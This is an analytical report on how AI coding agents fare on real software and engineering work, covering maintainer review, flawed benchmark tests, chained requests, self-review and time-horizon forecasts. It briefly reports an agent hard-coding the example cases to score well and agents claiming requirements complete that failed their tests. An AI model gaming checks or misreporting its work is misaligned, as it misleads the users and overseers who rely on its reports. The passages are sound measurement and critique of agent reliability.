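A project may still reject a patch that passes the tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the automatic tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, without knowing which patches came from people.

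The maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much such judgments vary. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches approved scored 50%. After this adjustment, approval rates were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic test scores. Without it, the gap was 35 points. Even allowing for their inconsistency, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

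The gap overstates how often the models failed to fix a bug. Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, but rejected others only for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. The models also had one attempt each, while a human developer can revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. METR says it isn't claiming a limit on what the models can do, and thinks better prompting might remove many of the objections.

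Small differences in scores can become large ones when researchers convert them into time horizons. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by the automatic tests but about eight minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. Both numbers are rough because most tasks in the benchmark are similar in length and the researchers had to extrapolate.

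METR also found that approval was rising about ten points a year more slowly than test scores. This evidence is weak, because the difference fell to four points, with a standard error of 12, when METR counted only models that had been the best at their release.

### Scores that are too low

Tests can also reject correct patches, as they did with the 40 that Jiang and colleagues found. In one Django task, the report described a crash with a Python `TypeError`. The models handled that error, but the hidden tests also required them to handle a `ValueError`, which was not in the report. In another task, a model stored the maximum length of a text box as text (for example, "10") instead of as a number. The resulting web page was identical, but the test accepted only a number.

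Accepting all 40 would raise the three models' combined success rate from 73% to 77%. Jiang and colleagues also retried tasks of this type that a model had failed every time, with a warning added to the prompt. For the first Django task, they warned that reports may be incomplete and that hidden tests often cover more than the report describes. All three models then handled both errors and passed. They could already write the code, but the original prompt hadn't made clear that it was required.

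Estimates of how many tasks have such defects vary widely. METR's maintainers reviewed rejected patches for 27 tasks and found only one task whose tests had rejected a valid fix. Epoch AI estimated that 5–10% of SWE-bench Verified tasks are flawed, counting ambiguous and impossible tasks as well as incorrect ones. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published by OpenAI in February 2026 when it gave up the benchmark, reported a much higher figure. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500.

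OpenAI's figure is higher than METR's partly because they examined different sets of tasks. As models improve, they solve most of the sound tasks, so defective ones make up a growing share of the tasks they still fail. A leading model's failure on an old benchmark is therefore weaker evidence that it lacks ability than the same failure would have been two years earlier.

High scores on the same tasks are also in doubt, because OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. If a test checks for a requirement the task doesn't state, a model that remembers the original patch can still pass, while one that works out its own sound fix may fail.

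## How models do at building something whole from one request

The owner of the online shop could also have asked an agent to build the whole shop. An engineer repairing a program can run the old version, see what goes wrong, and check afterwards that everything else still works. An agent building a new shop has no old version to run, so it must decide what the shop should do and when the work is finished.

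The request may also contain requirements that conflict. Suppose the owner wants customers to order without logging in, but also wants a basket filled on a phone to appear on the same customer's laptop. Without a login, the shop can't easily tell that both devices belong to one person, so the agent has to ask the owner or give something up. Early choices also restrict later ones. The agent might sensibly start by keeping every basket in one server's memory, then find that the request calls for a second server at Christmas, which can't read the first one's memory. By then the checkout, the stock count and the discount codes all depend on how the baskets are stored.

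In *VibeSWEBench*, Islam, Ali and colleagues criticise existing benchmarks for mostly testing code that a model writes in one turn from a tidy prompt. They argue that tests should reflect real work, in which developers give feedback along the way and agents recover from mistakes. Their benchmark covers building new software, adding features and repairing bugs.

Instructions can interfere with each other even when they don't conflict. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) varied the required output format, the model's assigned persona and the urgency of the wording. Some additions that did no harm alone made the code much worse in combination. But the GPT-4.1 models resisted the effect, and the required format helped o3-mini, which reasons before it answers. The study tested five OpenAI models, all now old, on single Python functions, so it is only weak evidence about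 the effect of many rules on a whole program. *SWE-DIVE* (2026) found that agents broke more working code when simulated users changed their requirements, though its preliminary results cover only 11 tasks.

### Good on the examples, poor on the rest

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, asked models to build AI agents for customers. Each customer provides a written description of a recurring job, such as translating scientific PDFs or answering questions from a database. Ten of the 25 requests are for a complete new agent, ten are for new features in an existing one, and five are for a better score from an agent that already works.

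The model building a new agent receives the written requirement and two example cases. It can submit drafts and see how they score on the examples. The researchers then freeze the finished agent and run it on six hidden cases, which also test parts of the requirement that the examples leave out. A language model grades each run from 0 to 100. All the new agents use the same model when they run, so differences in their scores should reflect how well they were built.

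Five models each built all ten new agents in the Codex harness. The 50 scores averaged 11.2, half were 3.4 or lower, and 20 were zero. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest average, 19.1, even though the grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the builders. The best average for adding new features to existing agents was 31.6.

Eleven of the 50 builds had a last score of 90 or more on the examples, but they averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases, no better than the builds as a whole. One of the 11 had hard-coded the two examples.

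Missing information can't explain much of this, because the requirement stated what the hidden cases tested. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro added features to existing agents, the feedback on its drafts often pointed out a requirement it had violated. In eight of ten commissions, the finished work still violated that requirement.

Wang and colleagues traced 270 runs of the new software on hidden cases, and 157 failed before anyone could grade the content, nearly always because the program crashed or ran out of time. These failures were hard to predict from the code alone. When a language model reviewed the code without running it, work that later scored zero got 44.2 for quality and the rest got 45.8, excluding the weakest builder.

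A build can also fail without crashing. In a case from *AppSci-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 built a customer-service agent for a bank. It wrote a policy for handling disputed card payments but left out the tools for fetching a customer's card transactions and for giving customers access to certain functions. In one conversation, the agent confirmed the customer's identity, recognised the type of dispute, and then transferred the customer without filing the dispute. The software reported no error. The agent succeeded in 6 of 97 scenarios.

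Wang and colleagues also varied the conditions of some builds, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the builder. Without any examples, all three attempts at the PDF translator scored zero. Two examples raised the average to 34, and two more did not raise it further. The translator scored 49 instead of 39 when the builder was told to write extra cases and run its agent from start to finish, but that difference is within the normal variation between builds. Prescribing a design did not help the translator, and it cut a slide-making agent's score from 30 to 7.

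That variation is a good reason to distrust the ranking of the models, since each agent was built only once in the main comparison. When GPT-5.6 Sol handled the same request for new features three times under the same conditions, it scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. The model could evidently do the job, but a customer who made the request once would probably have received one of the poor versions. There is also no reference solution to show how high a good engineer could score. The comparison left out GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so newer models may do better.

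### A plan, or another try

Long jobs leave more room for an early mistake to spoil later work. *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 jobs that would take an expert more than 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) on average. Some start from nothing, and others extend, repair or reorganise existing code. The researchers began with about a thousand university assignments and real workflows and discarded most of them, many because the Codex agent could already do them. Low scores on the remaining 20 therefore partly result from this selection.

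The best models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, completed 16.7% of their attempts. Opus 4.6 completed about half of the required steps on average, but 38% of its attempts ended with less than 30% of the steps done. Across all the models, between 12% and 30% of attempts broke something that had worked.

The researchers then gave two models different kinds of help:

| Help | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 |
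|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| Test results, then further attempts | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| A human plan at the start | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| Human advice on request, up to three times | 45.0% | 58.3% |
| Plan and advice | 50.0% | 61.7% |

For Opus 4.6, test results more than tripled the success rate, and a human plan did better than test results by only 3.3 percentage points. These figures don't support Feng and colleagues' own claim that the gains from further attempts are "marginal" and the gains from human help significantly higher. The plan's clearer advantage was speed, at 15 minutes rather than 44. The plan contained no code, though a good plan can still reveal much of the answer.

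Opus 4.6 could therefore do more than half of these jobs once it had feedback on which parts of its work were wrong, but a one-shot task provides no such feedback.

### Requirements scattered among colleagues

*LongCLI-Bench* gives the agent a document that states everything it must do, which employees seldom get. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) places agents in a simulated software company where they must find out most of the requirements themselves. The benchmark has 101 assignments, each in a different real project. The agent starts with a short handoff note and has 26 simulated colleagues, each with their own responsibilities and limited knowledge. It must ask the right people, search the workplace records, resolve contradictions and write code that passes hidden tests. According to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), the note averages a little over 200 words,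 and about six colleagues know the important requirements.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best of 11 models on the SWE-CoWork benchmark, according to *В бенчмарке SWE-CoWork агенты не смогли выполнить и 8% реальных задач* (2026), a reader's post on a Russian programmers' site. They passed about 63% of the tests for the requested changes, but GPT-6 Astra completed only eight assignments and Opus 5.5 only seven. None of the other nine models completed more than one.

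A simple calculation shows how so many passed tests can go with so few finished jobs. Suppose a job has n requirements and the agent meets each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all of them is

P(finished) = p^n.

| Requirements in the job | Finished if p = 0.63 | Finished if p = 0.79 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 79% |
| 3 | 25% | 49% |
| 6 | 6% | 24% |
| 10 | 1% | 9% |

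An agent that meets each requirement 63% of the time would complete about 6% of jobs with six independent requirements. To complete half of all jobs with 20 such requirements, it would have to meet each one about 97% of the time.

In an experiment that shows why the last column matters, Xuan gave GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, the complete requirements at the start. Their pass rates rose by about 16 percentage points, which for GPT-6 Astra means from about 63% to 79%. If each job had six independent requirements, completion should have risen from 6% to 24%, but it didn't change.

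The misses therefore can't be independent. Nearly every assignment seems to contain at least one requirement that agents fail even when told about it, along with others that they meet once they know. For example, if each assignment had nine ordinary requirements and one hard one that the agent meets 8% of the time, telling the agent everything could raise its success on the ordinary requirements from 69% to 87%, and its pass rate across all ten from 63% to 79%, but the agent could still never finish more than 8% of the assignments.

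These figures could result from difficult code, details that agents forget in a long job, or faulty tests that reject correct work, like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. Supplying the requirements removed about 16 of the 37 percentage points of failed tests, so the Russian post goes too far in concluding that agents understand the task but can't do it. Still, missing information doesn't explain why so few assignments were complete.

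The agents were better at finding the right colleague than at getting everything the colleague knew. Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the person responsible but obtained only 64% of the requirements colleagues held. When a colleague put off answering, agents often did not ask again. They also did not build some of what they had learned, and 31% of the requirements they reported as complete failed their tests. *SlackBench* (2026), which scatters a project's facts across chats, documents and code, found related weaknesses, such as accepting a false premise and not checking the work as a whole.

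*SWE-Clar* (2026) separates failures to learn what the client wants from failures to build it. Its 100 tasks come from freelance software jobs that paid at least $4,000 each. The client's first request always leaves something out, but the agent can question a simulated client. Evaluators then ask the agent about the requirements and separately test the software, which shows when an agent understood the requirements but built the wrong thing.

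A large gap between passed checks and finished work can occur even when the requirements aren't scattered. Stripe tested agents on connecting software to its payment system. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, reports that the average score was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check.

### Copying something that already works

Agents have also helped to finish a much larger job. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. With the help of AI agents, he ported its 535,496 lines of code to the programming language Rust in 11 days.

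The port had advantages that a one-shot task lacks. Anyone could answer most questions about what the new version of Bun should do by checking the existing one, and could run both on the same input to compare the results. Bun's developers had also made the main design choices years before. Sumner, who knew the program well, supervised the work and could notice a mistake before the agents built on it. The port is good evidence that agents can produce a very large amount of useful code under these conditions, but much weaker evidence that they could have designed Bun from a page of instructions.

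Agents can fall short even when they have a working version to copy. In *SWE-Recreation* (2026), agents explore an unfamiliar application through its interface and then rebuild it. None of the five systems tested got above 0.530 on the benchmark's combined score. They lost points both on features they never explored properly and on features they explored but built badly. An agent that only clicks through a program may never see how it handles an unusual input, whereas an agent porting Bun could read the original code.

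*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) similarly found that a single agent passed only about half of the hidden tests on three hard tasks that each required a whole program or library. The researchers avoided a benchmark that lets agents run the scoring tests, because an agent with those tests doesn't have to judge for itself whether its program is complete.

### Designing circuits and factories

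Chip design is the kind of physical engineering closest to programming. Designers describe a digital circuit in code and simulate it before anyone makes it. Manufacturing takes months, so they have a strong reason to get the design right the first time.

*DVBench* (2026) asks agents to build the software that checks a circuit design. This software feeds inputs to the design, uses its own model of the circuit to work out what should come out, and reports any difference. The evaluators run it on a correct design, which it should accept, and on ten versions with planted faults, which it should reject. GPT-6 Astra in Codex did best of 13 combinations of model and harness. On the 95 tasks, its software

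- compiled in all 95,
- accepted the correct design in 90,
- caught all ten faulty versions in 53, and
- met every requirement in 20.

The software caught about 86% of the planted faults on average. It caught all ten in 56% of the tasks, compared with the 22% expected if it had caught each fault independently, so its misses were concentrated in a minority of tasks. In *SWE-CoWork*, by contrast, nearly every job had something wrong with it. The software accepted the correct design in 90 tasks, but in 26 of them its model of the circuit made wrong predictions in a separate check, so acceptance was a poor sign that the software worked. An engineer who relied on such software could approve a faulty chip.

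In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents must rebuild a circuit after experimenting with the signals on its pins. In some runs, they also get guidance about its function. One of the circuits, ITA, multiplies and adds lists of numbers. GPT-6 Astra passed all 138 hidden tests in two of four attempts, and 133 in the other two. Its two perfect designs had 7–17% less area and 44% less delay than the original. Claude Opus 5.5 never passed more than one of the 138 tests. In attempts without guidance, it delivered a circuit with the result fixed at zero. With guidance, it worked out the arithmetic but got the control signals wrong.

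The models' ranking reversed on part of an Ethernet circuit, which handles network traffic. All four of GPT-6 Astra's designs scored above 99%, but each failed the same kind of test, in which the circuit must answer another device's request for its address. Opus 5.5 passed those tests every time. A failure by one leading model is therefore poor evidence that a task is beyond current AI. In one run with guidance, an agent ran 26 experiments of its own and found no mismatch, but the hidden tests then showed that the circuit never sent a required signal.

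Only three designs improved on the original when the evaluators combined power, area and delay. About 90% of the designs that passed every test used both more power and more area than the original, so an agent that reproduces what a circuit does has still done only part of an engineer's job.

Simulators can also test designs for larger systems. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 work on 18 tasks in a 3D factory simulator. One version of the software returns errors and warnings with every answer and checks a study before running it, so an agent can correct a design without building anything. But if the simulator is inaccurate, a design that works in it may still fail in a real factory. Reed raised the same objection to learning chip-making in a simulated plant.

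This problem is unusually small for digital circuits, because their designers can ignore most of the physics. The designer of a bracket or a pump has to allow for wear, imprecise manufacturing and flaws in the metal. A part could pass a test in a simulator that leaves these out, then crack in use. Success with digital circuits is therefore weak evidence that a model could design a sound mechanical part or a bridge from one request.

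## The view that models cannot judge their own work

GPT-6 Astra's circuit-checking software caught every planted fault in only 53 of 95 tasks, but the model submitted it anyway. In many of the failures described so far, the model could likewise write most of what the job needed but didn't detect what was wrong with the result. One possible explanation is that today's models can't reliably tell correct work from incorrect work, including their own, so they stop when the work appears correct. This is the strongest case that silent misses are caused by missing ability rather than a shortage of information or time.

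### Twenty requests in a row

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured what happens when an agent builds on its own earlier work and nobody corrects it. They divided the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 consecutive changes. For each change, a language model wrote a specification based on the tests the developers had added.

The agent receives the first specification and the old code, and submits its work when it believes it has finished. Hidden tests grade the submission, but the agent doesn't see the result. Each later request, up to the twentieth, opens a new conversation with the code left by the previous one, and the agent doesn't know that the requests form a chain.

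The first request for the online shop might be to add discount codes. The specification requires the discount to be applied before tax, but the agent applies it after. The agent's own test still passes because the test basket has no tax. When a later request is to add refunds, the agent calculates each refund from the wrong total.

An agent completes a chain if the final code passes all of the chain's hidden tests. A stricter measure also requires each request to pass at its own step, without ever breaking a test that had passed. Here are five of the ten models that Cuadron and Gupta tested:

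| Model | Single requests on the developers' code | Requests within chains | Chains completed | Chains completed, strict measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 84.0% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.2% | 75.2% | 53.2% | 38.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93.4% | 73.0% | 51.2% | 39.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 95.1% | 68.8% | 44.2% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.6% | 66.2% | 39.2% | 27.5% |

The ten models completed about 95% of single requests on average when they started from correct code. Within chains, they completed between 66% and 84% of the requests, and they finished 51% of the chains, or about 39% by the strict measure.

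Messy code doesn't explain the drop. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same request on two codebases, one written by the developers and one by the agent itself, after checking that both were correct. On average, the agents did only one percentage point worse on their own code.

Undetected mistakes in earlier code mattered much more. Averaged over the ten models, a request failed about 6.5% of the time when no earlier request was still failing, 12% when one was, 18% when two were and 26% when three or more were. Some of this increase occurs because difficult requests tend to follow one another. To allow for that, Cuadron and Gupta reran requests that came after a mistake, this time on the developers' correct code. The requests then failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often.

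The figures for requests within chains are lower than this breakdown would suggest. Opus 4.8 completed 66.2% of these requests, slightly below its success rate on requests with three or more failures beneath them. The chain figures probably also reflect damage inherited from earlier requests.

For all but one of the models, the most common mistake was breaking something unrelated to the request. In 23–43% of attempts, the agent broke a previously passing test while working on a later request, usually a test of its own earlier work. Agents later fixed only 14–33% of test failures. They wrote and ran their own tests, but passing those tests barely lowered the chance of a miss.

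### How small errors add up

If an agent gets each request right with a probability of 95%, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of getting 20 in a row right is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36.

This is close to the 39% the models scored on the strict measure. Cuadron and Gupta put the failure rate at 3–6% per request, depending on the model, which gives chances between 54% and 29%, while the strict scores range from 56% to 28%. To complete 90% of such chains without a mistake, an agent could fail no more than about one request in 190. The models do better on the ordinary measure because they sometimes fix their mistakes before the chain ends.

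The failure rate doesn't fall as a chain goes on, so agents don't become more reliable by working longer on the same project. But their failures are concentrated in certain chains. On the first attempt, all ten models failed the same 16% of the chains, and all ten completed another 16%. If success were independent from model to model, fewer than one chain in the whole set would have fallen into either group. A 5% failure rate is therefore an average over many requests that models nearly always complete and a few that they usually fail.

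Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, applied similar arithmetic to METR's time horizons in his 2025 essay *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* He supposed that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of a skilled person's work. If T₅₀ is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

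S(t) = (1/2)^(t/T₅₀).

Success then decays like a radioactive substance, with T₅₀ as its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Setting S equal to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

T₈₀ = T₅₀ × ln(1/0.8) / ln 2 ≈ 0.32 × T₅₀.

If Ord is right, an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours would have an 80% horizon of about 77 minutes and a 99% horizon of three and a half minutes. An agent that completes long tasks half the time could therefore be limited to rather short ones at the reliability most employers would want.

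Measured 50% and 80% horizons can be further apart than Ord's formula predicts. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR measured a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. The model failed more short tasks than a constant failure rate predicts, or completed more long ones. This would happen if tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, as the requests in the chains do. An agent that recovers from some of its mistakes would also do better on long tasks than the formula predicts. METR's measurements are rough, especially for long tasks, but a threefold discrepancy is a good reason not to calculate one horizon from another.

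### Asking models to find the mistakes

Compounding would matter much less if a second agent could catch the first one's mistakes. Cuadron and Gupta tested this by asking each of the ten models to review 2,180 finished implementations. Half were wrong implementations that agents had submitted in the chains. Each was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request in another attempt. The reviewers could write and run tests before accepting or rejecting an implementation.

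Since half of the work was correct, a reviewer that accepted everything would have been right 50% of the time. The models were right 53% of the time on average, and the best was right about 58% of the time. The four Claude models, the two GLM models and Kimi K3 were lenient, accepting between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations. The three OpenAI models were strict, but they also rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct implementations. Telling a lenient model to be stricter would probably just replace wrong acceptances with wrong rejections.

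These mistakes were unusually hard to find. The agent that wrote each wrong implementation had missed the mistake, typically with its own tests passing, so the sample leaves out mistakes that agents notice and correct while they work. A reviewer that caught most ordinary bugs could still do badly on this sample.

But the correct twins make the result harder to dismiss. In every pair, the same model had written both a right answer and a wrong one, so it could do the task at least sometimes. Yet neither it nor the other nine models could reliably tell which was right.

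Faulty specifications could produce the same pattern. If a hidden test requires a detail that the specification leaves out, one attempt may include it by luck while another does not, and a reviewer who sees only the specification cannot tell which will pass. Cuadron and Gupta tried to prevent this. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 between them solved 78% of the specifications without seeing the tests. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 then searched the rest for missing requirements, and the researchers either had each specification rewritten or kept it as difficult but fair. Models from three companies also had to approve every specification.

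However, no person has yet reviewed the specifications, and the models that write, solve and approve them may all miss the same defects. This is the most serious reservation about the review experiment, because it affects the claim that there were mistakes to find. Human-written tasks have had many similar defects, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed.

### One message

In another experiment, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent after each failed request that verification had failed, without saying what was wrong, and gave it one chance to repair its work. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from one percentage point to 22, and was statistically significant for seven of the ten models. Without the message, agents repaired 8–30% of newly failing tests during the next request, compared with 28–60% when they received it.

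After a successful repair, the next request failed no more often than it did on code that had been right from the start. But repairs sometimes broke other things, and the share of chains in which a passing test began to fail rose by three to nine percentage points.

Cuadron and Gupta also checked whether extra time or compliance could explain the gain. Restarting the agent on the same code without the message didn't help, so extra time alone wasn't the reason. They also told two OpenAI models at random that correct work was wrong. About 98% of these needless repair rounds left the work passing, which suggests that the agents did not simply discard whatever was rejected. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most two points, while rejecting every second one removed most of the gain.

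Repeatedly telling the models only that their answer was wrong had diminishing returns. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 fixed about 30% of their wrong answers after one rejection and 54–59% after eight, and no round after the fourth added more than three percentage points. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rejections without details, so an engineer who describes the failure she saw will save the agent several guesses.

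Cuadron and Gupta conclude that the agents are weak at checking their work rather than at writing it. They recommend that users try out each feature before asking for the next one, and that developers train models to certify their work as well as produce it. The recommendation to users follows fairly directly from the results, but the diagnosis needs more care because the two experiments support somewhat different conclusions.

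The agents could find some of their own mistakes once they knew that one existed, so they had unused ability. They may have stopped looking too soon, a habit that training could produce without any deliberate cheating by the agent. But more than 40% of the misses remained after eight rejections, and the models did badly in the review experiment even though checking was their only task. Missing ability or a faulty specification explains those failures better than carelessness does. Other harnesses didn't raise completion either.

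The benchmark also covers a narrow kind of work. All the projects are in Python, and the median one starts with about 420 lines of code. When Cuadron and Gupta traced which requests used functions or modules from earlier ones, the longest sequence in a typical chain had six links, so a chain of 20 requests doesn't contain 20 steps that each depend on the last. In larger programs, an early mistake might spread in more ways. No people attempted the chains, so nobody knows how often a good engineer would complete one without feedback.

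### Work that nobody can check quickly

If models depend on outside feedback to find their mistakes, they should do worse on tasks where that feedback is slow or people disagree about what is correct. A programmer can often test a repair in seconds, but it may take months to learn whether a new research direction works.

METR added some work of this kind to its tests in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. This is no faster than the 89-day doubling time that METR (2026) estimated in January for the period since 2024.

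The models did worse on tasks that required judgement. In one task, they designed new tests of AI ability, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both tasks use human opinion as the standard, and a useful new test is hard for anyone to design. Still, the results fit the idea that models are weakest when they have to decide for themselves what counts as good.

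Even when work has a clear measure of success, a single measurement can be too noisy to trust. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, with budgets of up to $10,000 per run. Training times vary a little from run to run, so an agent can mistake luck for an improvement. Careful checking showed that the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. Engineers had already made the training more than 20 times faster, so even small gains were hard to find.

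### What happens inside the laboratories

AI companies have begun to publish how often agents succeed at the work their own researchers give them. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. The rates differed greatly by the kind of work, and the news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives two that complete the picture:

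| Kind of work | Success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

Agents did worst on the code that runs models for users, even though people can test much of it. They did well at answering questions, where a wrong answer may be harder to spot. Their performance therefore didn't track how easy the work was to check. The code may simply be more difficult, or the estimates may overrate work whose faults are hard to see, since a slightly misleading answer is harder to notice than a crash.

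Human help also makes the figures harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that in OpenAI's earlier data, up to July, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents still need close supervision because work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting. OpenAI's own researchers were therefore dealing with hidden mistakes in the agents' work.

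In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear requests and broken tools. Extrapolating METR's benchmark would give task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam thinks figures like these show that the famous charts are misleading.

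Part of this gap comes from how people measure task length. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the code, and someone who knows it well may be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers' work, so they may be closer to the time someone familiar with the code would take. If that accounted for the full factor of ten, the remaining gap with OpenAI would be about 3.3-fold, or less than two doublings.

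METR's tasks also differ from office work in ways that favour the agents. Witkin says in *Against the METR graph* that very few of METR's original tasks punished a single mistake, and that no model then exceeded a 30% success rate on the messier half of them. Those models are old now, but the scarcity of tasks that punish a single mistake still matters to anyone applying a time horizon to a chain of dependent jobs.

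Naam's more important claim is that real work is also improving more slowly than the benchmark. OpenAI's figures allow a rough check. In Ord's formula, the half-life at a fixed task length is inversely proportional to −ln S, so the growth between two dates is

ln(0.23) / ln(0.46) ≈ 1.9

for tasks of two to four hours, and ln(0.13) / ln(0.35) ≈ 1.9 for tasks of four to eight. The half-life nearly doubled in seven months on both measures, which implies a doubling time of about seven and a half months, twice METR's.

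That calculation has the same faults as Ord's model. If agents succeed at 46% of the shorter tasks, the formula predicts a success rate of 0.46², or 21%, on tasks twice as long, but the actual rate was 35%. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The true improvement was faster than the figures show if researchers gave better models harder work, and slower if they learned to delegate tasks that suit an agent. The figures support Naam on the direction of the difference, but they are too uncertain to show how large it is.

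### Can a language model make the leap?

Slower progress is still progress. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues for a limit that more of the same progress wouldn't remove. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, distinguishes three kinds of reasoning:

- *Deduction* works out what follows from known rules.
- *Induction* finds a rule that fits many examples.
- *Abduction* invents an explanation for something surprising.

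He thinks language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but are structurally incapable of the abduction that scientific discovery requires.

Zahavy draws the opposite lesson for language models from general relativity, which Yudkowsky used to show how far a mind can get with little data. Newton's theory fitted almost every measurement, and astronomers explained the drift in Mercury's orbit by supposing an unseen planet was disturbing it. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Einstein imagined what a person would feel while falling or accelerating, and turned that into new assumptions about nature. Zahavy proposes that machines would need a realistic simulation of the physical world to do the same.

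He concedes that a modern model could plausibly derive the equations if it were given Einstein's assumptions. It might also spot the conflict between Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's theory of light, but finding that conflict is easier than inventing the assumptions that resolve it. Cuadron and Gupta's models had almost the opposite problem, since they could often write correct code but couldn't recognise it.

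Einstein also misjudged his own work. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations for general relativity. They discarded them because a mistaken check seemed to show that the equations didn't agree with Newton's law for weak gravity, and they lost two years. Even excellent reasoners sometimes reject correct work, so imperfect judgement can't be what separates models from people.

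Debugging is abduction on a small scale, because an engineer sees a crash and has to guess what caused it. Claude Opus 5 solved 65% of the SWE-bench Science tasks in which it had to discover the cause of a scientific puzzle. That is evidence against any claim that language models can't form explanations at all. Zahavy could answer that bugs have familiar types of causes, while Einstein had to invent a new type of explanation. His argument may then be true of scientific revolutions but explain little about why an agent fails at a repair.

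There is little evidence from between these extremes. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind the safety work and the final training of its latest models. But some who worked on the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra said they had developed ideas together with Codex, and one said it had suggested important ones. These recollections count somewhat against calling models "incapable", though they come from a few employees of the company that sells Codex, and a useful suggestion is far from a new theory of gravity.

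### Whether the trend will overtake the limits

People who expect rapid progress can accept most of these weaknesses and still argue that they won't last. If a benchmark overstates the real horizon tenfold, the real horizon needs only 3.3 doublings to reach the benchmark's figure, which would take about a year at METR's latest pace. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* made this argument in 2025, when the pace was slower. Naam accepts the arithmetic and notes that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings.

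Past forecasts also give sceptics reason for caution. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she predicted in January that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by March she thought her forecast was much too low. Cotra, who now works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its uncertainty range was about 5 to 66 hours.

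Progress may even be speeding up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises a separate METR study of Anthropic, which found that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the study as showing no clear bottleneck ahead. METR itself had seen no major obstacle for the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in that conclusion. It also warned that the study's index covers tasks that are easy to verify and might overstate the real gain.

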